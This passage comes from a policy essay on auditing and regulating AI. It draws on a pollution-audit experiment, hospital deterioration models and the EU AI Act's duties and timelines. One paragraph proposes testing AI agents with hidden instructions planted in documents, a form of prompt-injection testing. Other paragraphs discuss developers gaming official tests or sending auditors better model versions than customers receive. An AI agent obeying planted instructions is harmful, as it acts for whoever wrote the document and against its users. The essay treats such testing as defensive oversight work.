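Near the end, the colleges also re-checked factories in the usual system, where auditors weren't expecting it. For one air pollutant, the auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of the factories just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, the usual audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 under the new arrangement.

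Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly on the factories assigned to them than on those that had hired them. This is good evidence that the arrangement, rather than better auditors, led to more honest reporting.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the average was 191 and the legal limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

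The average drop depends heavily on a few very dirty factories. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Factories that slightly exceeded the limit had little reason to improve, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. It did use those penalties, and about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment.

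Honest audits might have achieved much less under a regulator that never acted on them, and this matters for AI. The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without re-checks. Reports became more accurate when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing.

The reform cost roughly $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively value the reduction in pollution at $7,300. AI audits could cost much more, since an assigned auditor may have to learn a complicated system that a bank's usual auditor already knows. That is a good reason not to change auditors every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, though auditors would then have more time to become friendly with the company. They also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with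 auditors after the two years of the study.

### What would count as a re-check for AI

A re-checker could run the same version of the hospital's deterioration model on the same patient records and count again. If the auditor reported that the model caught 40 of 50 patients who deteriorated, the re-checker should also get 40, unless somebody made a mistake or lied. AI of this kind is easier to re-check than a chimney, because a chimney's smoke changes from day to day.

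But an auditor who chose an easy month would pass that test, so the re-checker should also draw a fresh sample of patients. Like monthly scores, results from only 50 deteriorating patients vary a lot by chance, so a small re-check would reveal only large exaggerations.

The hospital would have to keep a copy of every version of the model, along with the records as they stood when the model made each prediction. If the re-check used records that included treatment ordered after the prediction, the model could look much better than it was on the ward. The copy should come from the hospital's own server, because a developer could send auditors a better version than its customers have, just as Gujarat's factories knew the audit dates and could clean up for the day.

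Other systems are harder to re-check. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so re-checkers would have to ask it many times and have clinicians judge the answers. A bank won't know for a year whether a borrower defaults. To test security, a re-checker could hide a harmless instruction in a document and count how often an AI agent follows it. The re-checker would have to change the wording each time, because the developer can learn to block a familiar attack. Even then, an agent that resists one attack may not resist others.

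### Tests in use and approvals that expire

Epic's sepsis model performed much worse in Michigan than expected from the developer's figures. This is the strongest evidence from medicine for testing a model where people will use it. A rule could require that test before staff rely on the model. The developer would pay into a central fund, and the regulator would assign the tester.

Small hospitals would struggle with this, because one with five deteriorating patients a month needs ten months to collect 50 cases. Independent hospitals already test their models least, and some might drop a useful model rather than pay for a test. A shared testing service could combine records from similar hospitals, though it might miss a problem that affects only one of them.

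Testing before use doesn't cover what happens later. Regulators could make approvals expire after, say, two years unless the maker shows how the product has performed in real use. The support for this is indirect. Many recalled AI devices were first recalled within a year, and some problems arose because staff used a device in unexpected ways. Nobody seems to have tested whether expiring approvals make AI safer.

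The evidence could take a lot of work to collect. To be 95% confident that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, clinicians would have to review about 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take 250 hours.

A bigger problem is that officials may be unwilling to withdraw a product that hundreds of hospitals depend on, so renewal could become a formality. It might be more realistic to stop new sales when the deadline passes and end existing use only if the maker still has no good evidence six months later.

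### Reports, stop orders and examiners

Incident reports would be far more useful if companies also had to report how much they use a system. We know Waymo's crash rate only because it publishes its mileage. A hospital could report how many patients its model scored, and a bank how many payments its agent made.

Companies may regard these figures as trade secrets, and they can manipulate them. Suppose an agent makes ten wrong payments out of 1,000. If the company counts every file the agent opened as a "use", it can report ten errors in 100,000 uses. The regulator must define what counts as a use. Even a well-defined rate depends on which failures the company notices, so the regulator also needs another source of data on at least some of the errors, such as medical records.

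The power to halt a system has clearer support. California's orders took Cruise's cars off the road and Waymo's off the freeway. But halting a system also removes its benefits. If the hospital's model helps doctors reach ten extra patients a month, switching it off could lead to deaths. Officials can also be slow to act, as the FAA was between the two 737 MAX crashes.

Setting thresholds in advance and requiring steps short of a shutdown may help. A rule could say that if the model catches fewer than 65% of deteriorating patients in a re-check, the hospital must increase bedside checks within a day and fix or replace the model within a month. Officials would then need the power to stop the model completely only if it posed a serious danger or the hospital ignored the deadline. Hospitals would also need to practise working without the model.

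The regulator needs staff who can run the tests, just as the savings-bank supervisors could judge a loan. Few agencies can afford enough AI specialists, but several could share a laboratory. Examiners could test the model on the hospital's own computers so that patient records never leave the building.

The strongest argument against official tests is that developers will train their models to pass them. A model's test scores could then improve while its performance on the ward stays the same or even gets worse. Testing on new patients each time reduces this risk because the developer can't know the cases in advance. But the risk remains if the test measures the wrong thing, such as how often the model is right instead of how early it raises the alarm.

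### When a changed model needs a new check

A rule can also require checks when the model changes instead of on fixed dates. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

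Requiring a new review when a change affects compliance is sensible, but the developer will often be the first to judge whether it does, and may not know without testing. A rule could instead require a fixed set of tests on every version, and a full review only if the results get worse.

Suppose the old version catches 40 of 50 deteriorating patients and the new version catches 36 of the same 50. The new version misses seven patients the old one caught and catches three the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. With five times as many patients, the same pattern would be 35 against 15, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. The regulator would therefore need large sets of test cases to avoid blocking good updates or missing bad ones.

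Any rule of this kind also gives developers a reason to update less often, which could be dangerous when a delayed security fix leaves a known weakness open. Developers should be able to release urgent security fixes immediately and run the full tests afterwards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's high-risk duties are a mixture of these approaches, but they depend more on documents and management than on measured results:

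| Duty | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Risk and quality management | A process, with records to show that it exists |
| Technical documentation and logs | A description of the system and a record of its operation |
| Human oversight | Controls that let people understand, override and stop the system |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level of performance, with no general minimum |
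| Monitoring after sale | A plan, and data on how the system performs in use |
| Serious-incident reports | Reports of actual harm, without figures on how much people use the system |

The duty on accuracy comes closest to a result rule, but it will mean little until someone decides what level is appropriate. European standards bodies are supposed to help by writing technical standards. A developer that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one such standard, which covers quality management. Developers of high-risk AI therefore have no official standard yet for how accurate their systems must be.

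For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and consumer credit, developers assess their own systems before sale. National authorities, generally the financial supervisors in the case of banks, can check later. Medical devices that need outside certification go to a "notified body", usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. National authorities oversee these bodies, but the payment works much as it did in Gujarat before the experiment. Certificates for AI in medical devices expire after at most five years.

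A hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The Act doesn't specifically require the hospital to test the system on its own patients.

Authorities can make a company correct a system or take it off the market, including one that complies with the Act but still poses a risk. They can also test systems, but they get access to source code only if tests based on the developer's data and documents have proved insufficient. How authorities use these powers will probably matter more than the wording of the documentation duties.

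None of the main high-risk duties has started yet. After the July 2026 amendments, the dates are these:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed uses, such as hiring, consumer credit and parts of the electricity supply |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also gives the European Commission until August 2, 2027 to decide where existing product laws can replace duties under the Act, which is allowed only where the product law gives equal or better protection. If the Commission compares only the wording of the two laws, it could miss differences in enforcement, which mattered in the case of the savings banks around Texas.

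Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little actual testing could make the same complaint about the delay.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, looked at how companies were preparing for the Act. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. Participants broadly supported the Act's aims, but companies complained of duplicate documents, conflicting definitions and high costs, especially for small firms. The responses they described included avoiding high-risk products, complying vaguely and deliberately not complying after weighing the costs.

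The paperwork view would predict this. However, the researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the study can't show how common these responses are. It also took place before the high-risk duties applied, and the German AI Association supported the study.

Hacker and colleagues propose replacing rigid or redundant requirements with performance-based criteria and relying more on sector law. The amendments shifted towards sector law for machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers were concerned that the machinery law and the AI Act would overlap. Performance criteria would be an improvement only if someone other than the developer measured performance.

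### Would cheaper documents help?

AI may soon make much of this paperwork very cheap. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI agents will increasingly write reports, follow changes in the law, run safety tests and watch for incidents. They expect some burdens to remain. An AI agent can't guard a building or shorten a waiting period that the law sets at six months.

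O'Keefe and Frazier suggest delaying some rules until compliance is cheap. Their example is a law against exporting AI models that could help someone without advanced training make a dangerous pathogen. The law would take effect only once a tool could identify covered models for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1%. This "automatability trigger" would protect small companies from high costs. However, they acknowledge that the dangerous models could arrive before the tool does. The trigger therefore suits rules against modest harms better than rules against catastrophes.

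Cheaper documents alone wouldn't reduce paper compliance. In the earlier deterrence example, a hospital paid $10,000 to write a report and $200,000 to test its model. If AI makes the report free, the hospital saves $10,000 whether it tests the model or only pretends to. When inspectors only read reports, pretending is still $180,000 a year cheaper after expected fines.

If AI also cut the cost of a test to $15,000, testing would cost less than the $20,000 in expected fines for pretending. But if AI wrote reports so convincing that inspectors noticed a missing test on 1% of visits instead of 4%, the expected fines would fall to $5,000 and pretending would be cheaper again.

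I therefore expect automation to worsen paper compliance under rules that ask mainly for documents, and possibly to reduce it under rules that require tests officials can repeat. A long, careful report used to be weak evidence that somebody at the company had thought about the problem, but it is hardly evidence at all when software can produce one in a minute. Regulators can use AI too, but if they only use it to read the reports, companies may learn to write reports that pass the automated review.

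O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest inspecting companies less often if they use approved compliance software. They would deny this benefit to companies that mislead or manipulate the software. But regulators need some inspections to find out which companies do that, so they should keep inspecting a random sample of the companies that use the software.

### Building an evaluation into the rule

The EU plans to evaluate its AI Act, but it didn't design the rules to make evaluation easy. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a law firm's guide from before the amendments, gives August 2, 2029 as the Commission's deadline for reporting. That would be only a year after the last duties for high-risk systems begin. Those duties start on two dates eight months apart, depending on the type of product, so a comparison during the gap would mostly show how hiring software differs from medical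 devices.

A better design would let chance decide who goes first. Suppose a regulator covers 400 separately run hospitals that use models to predict deterioration. The new rule requires a yearly test on each hospital's own patients, and any hospital whose model fails must fix it or stop using it. The regulator has enough testers for only half the hospitals at first, so it holds a lottery:

| | First 200 hospitals | Other 200 hospitals |
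|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Researchers collect data | Researchers collect data |
| Years 2 and 3 | The rule applies | The rule does not apply yet |
| Year 4 | The regulator decides whether to keep the rule | The rule starts if the regulator keeps it |

Before the lottery, the regulator would publish the outcomes it planned to measure, so that nobody could later pick whichever result looked best. The main outcome could be the share of patients who get treatment within an hour of their blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate crossing a fixed limit. Researchers can measure this even at hospitals that stop using their model. If they measured only the accuracy of the models still in use, the rule could look successful just because hospitals had switched off the inaccurate ones.

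They should also record deaths, staff hours, how many patients each model correctly flags, how many false alarms it raises, and whether authorised testers can break into the system. Deaths matter most, but they have so many other causes that even a useful rule might not change the total noticeably.

The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about three percentage points if hospitals each have about 600 such patients a year and treat 60% of them within an hour on average, with most hospitals between 40% and 80%. Using each hospital's year 1 results as a baseline could reduce the detectable improvement to just under two points.

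A second lottery could test whether who chooses and pays the tester affects false passes when all testers are subject to re-checks, a question the Gujarat experiment left open. Among the first 200 hospitals, a random half would choose and pay their own testers, and the regulator would assign and pay testers for the rest. Each year, officials would re-check a random 20% of both groups without warning. Two years would provide 40 re-checks in each group, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in false passes as large as Gujarat's.

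The regulator should also commit in advance to how it will act on the results. For example, it could extend the rule if treatment within an hour improved by at least two points, drop it if the results ruled out an improvement that large, and otherwise collect another year of data.

If both groups used the same model, a developer's fix would reach both and complicate the comparison. Researchers could record every update and compare both groups with hospitals outside the regulator's area, although those hospitals wouldn't have been randomly assigned to be outside it.

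Nobody yet knows whether the safety rule helps, and if the regulator can't test all the hospitals at once, some have to wait anyway. Both points answer the objection to making 200 hospitals wait for the rule. A more serious objection is that AI changes so quickly that hospitals may have replaced their year 1 models by year 4. We would then learn little from the results about any particular model, but they could still show whether independent tests and surprise re-checks lead hospitals to take better care of whatever model they use.
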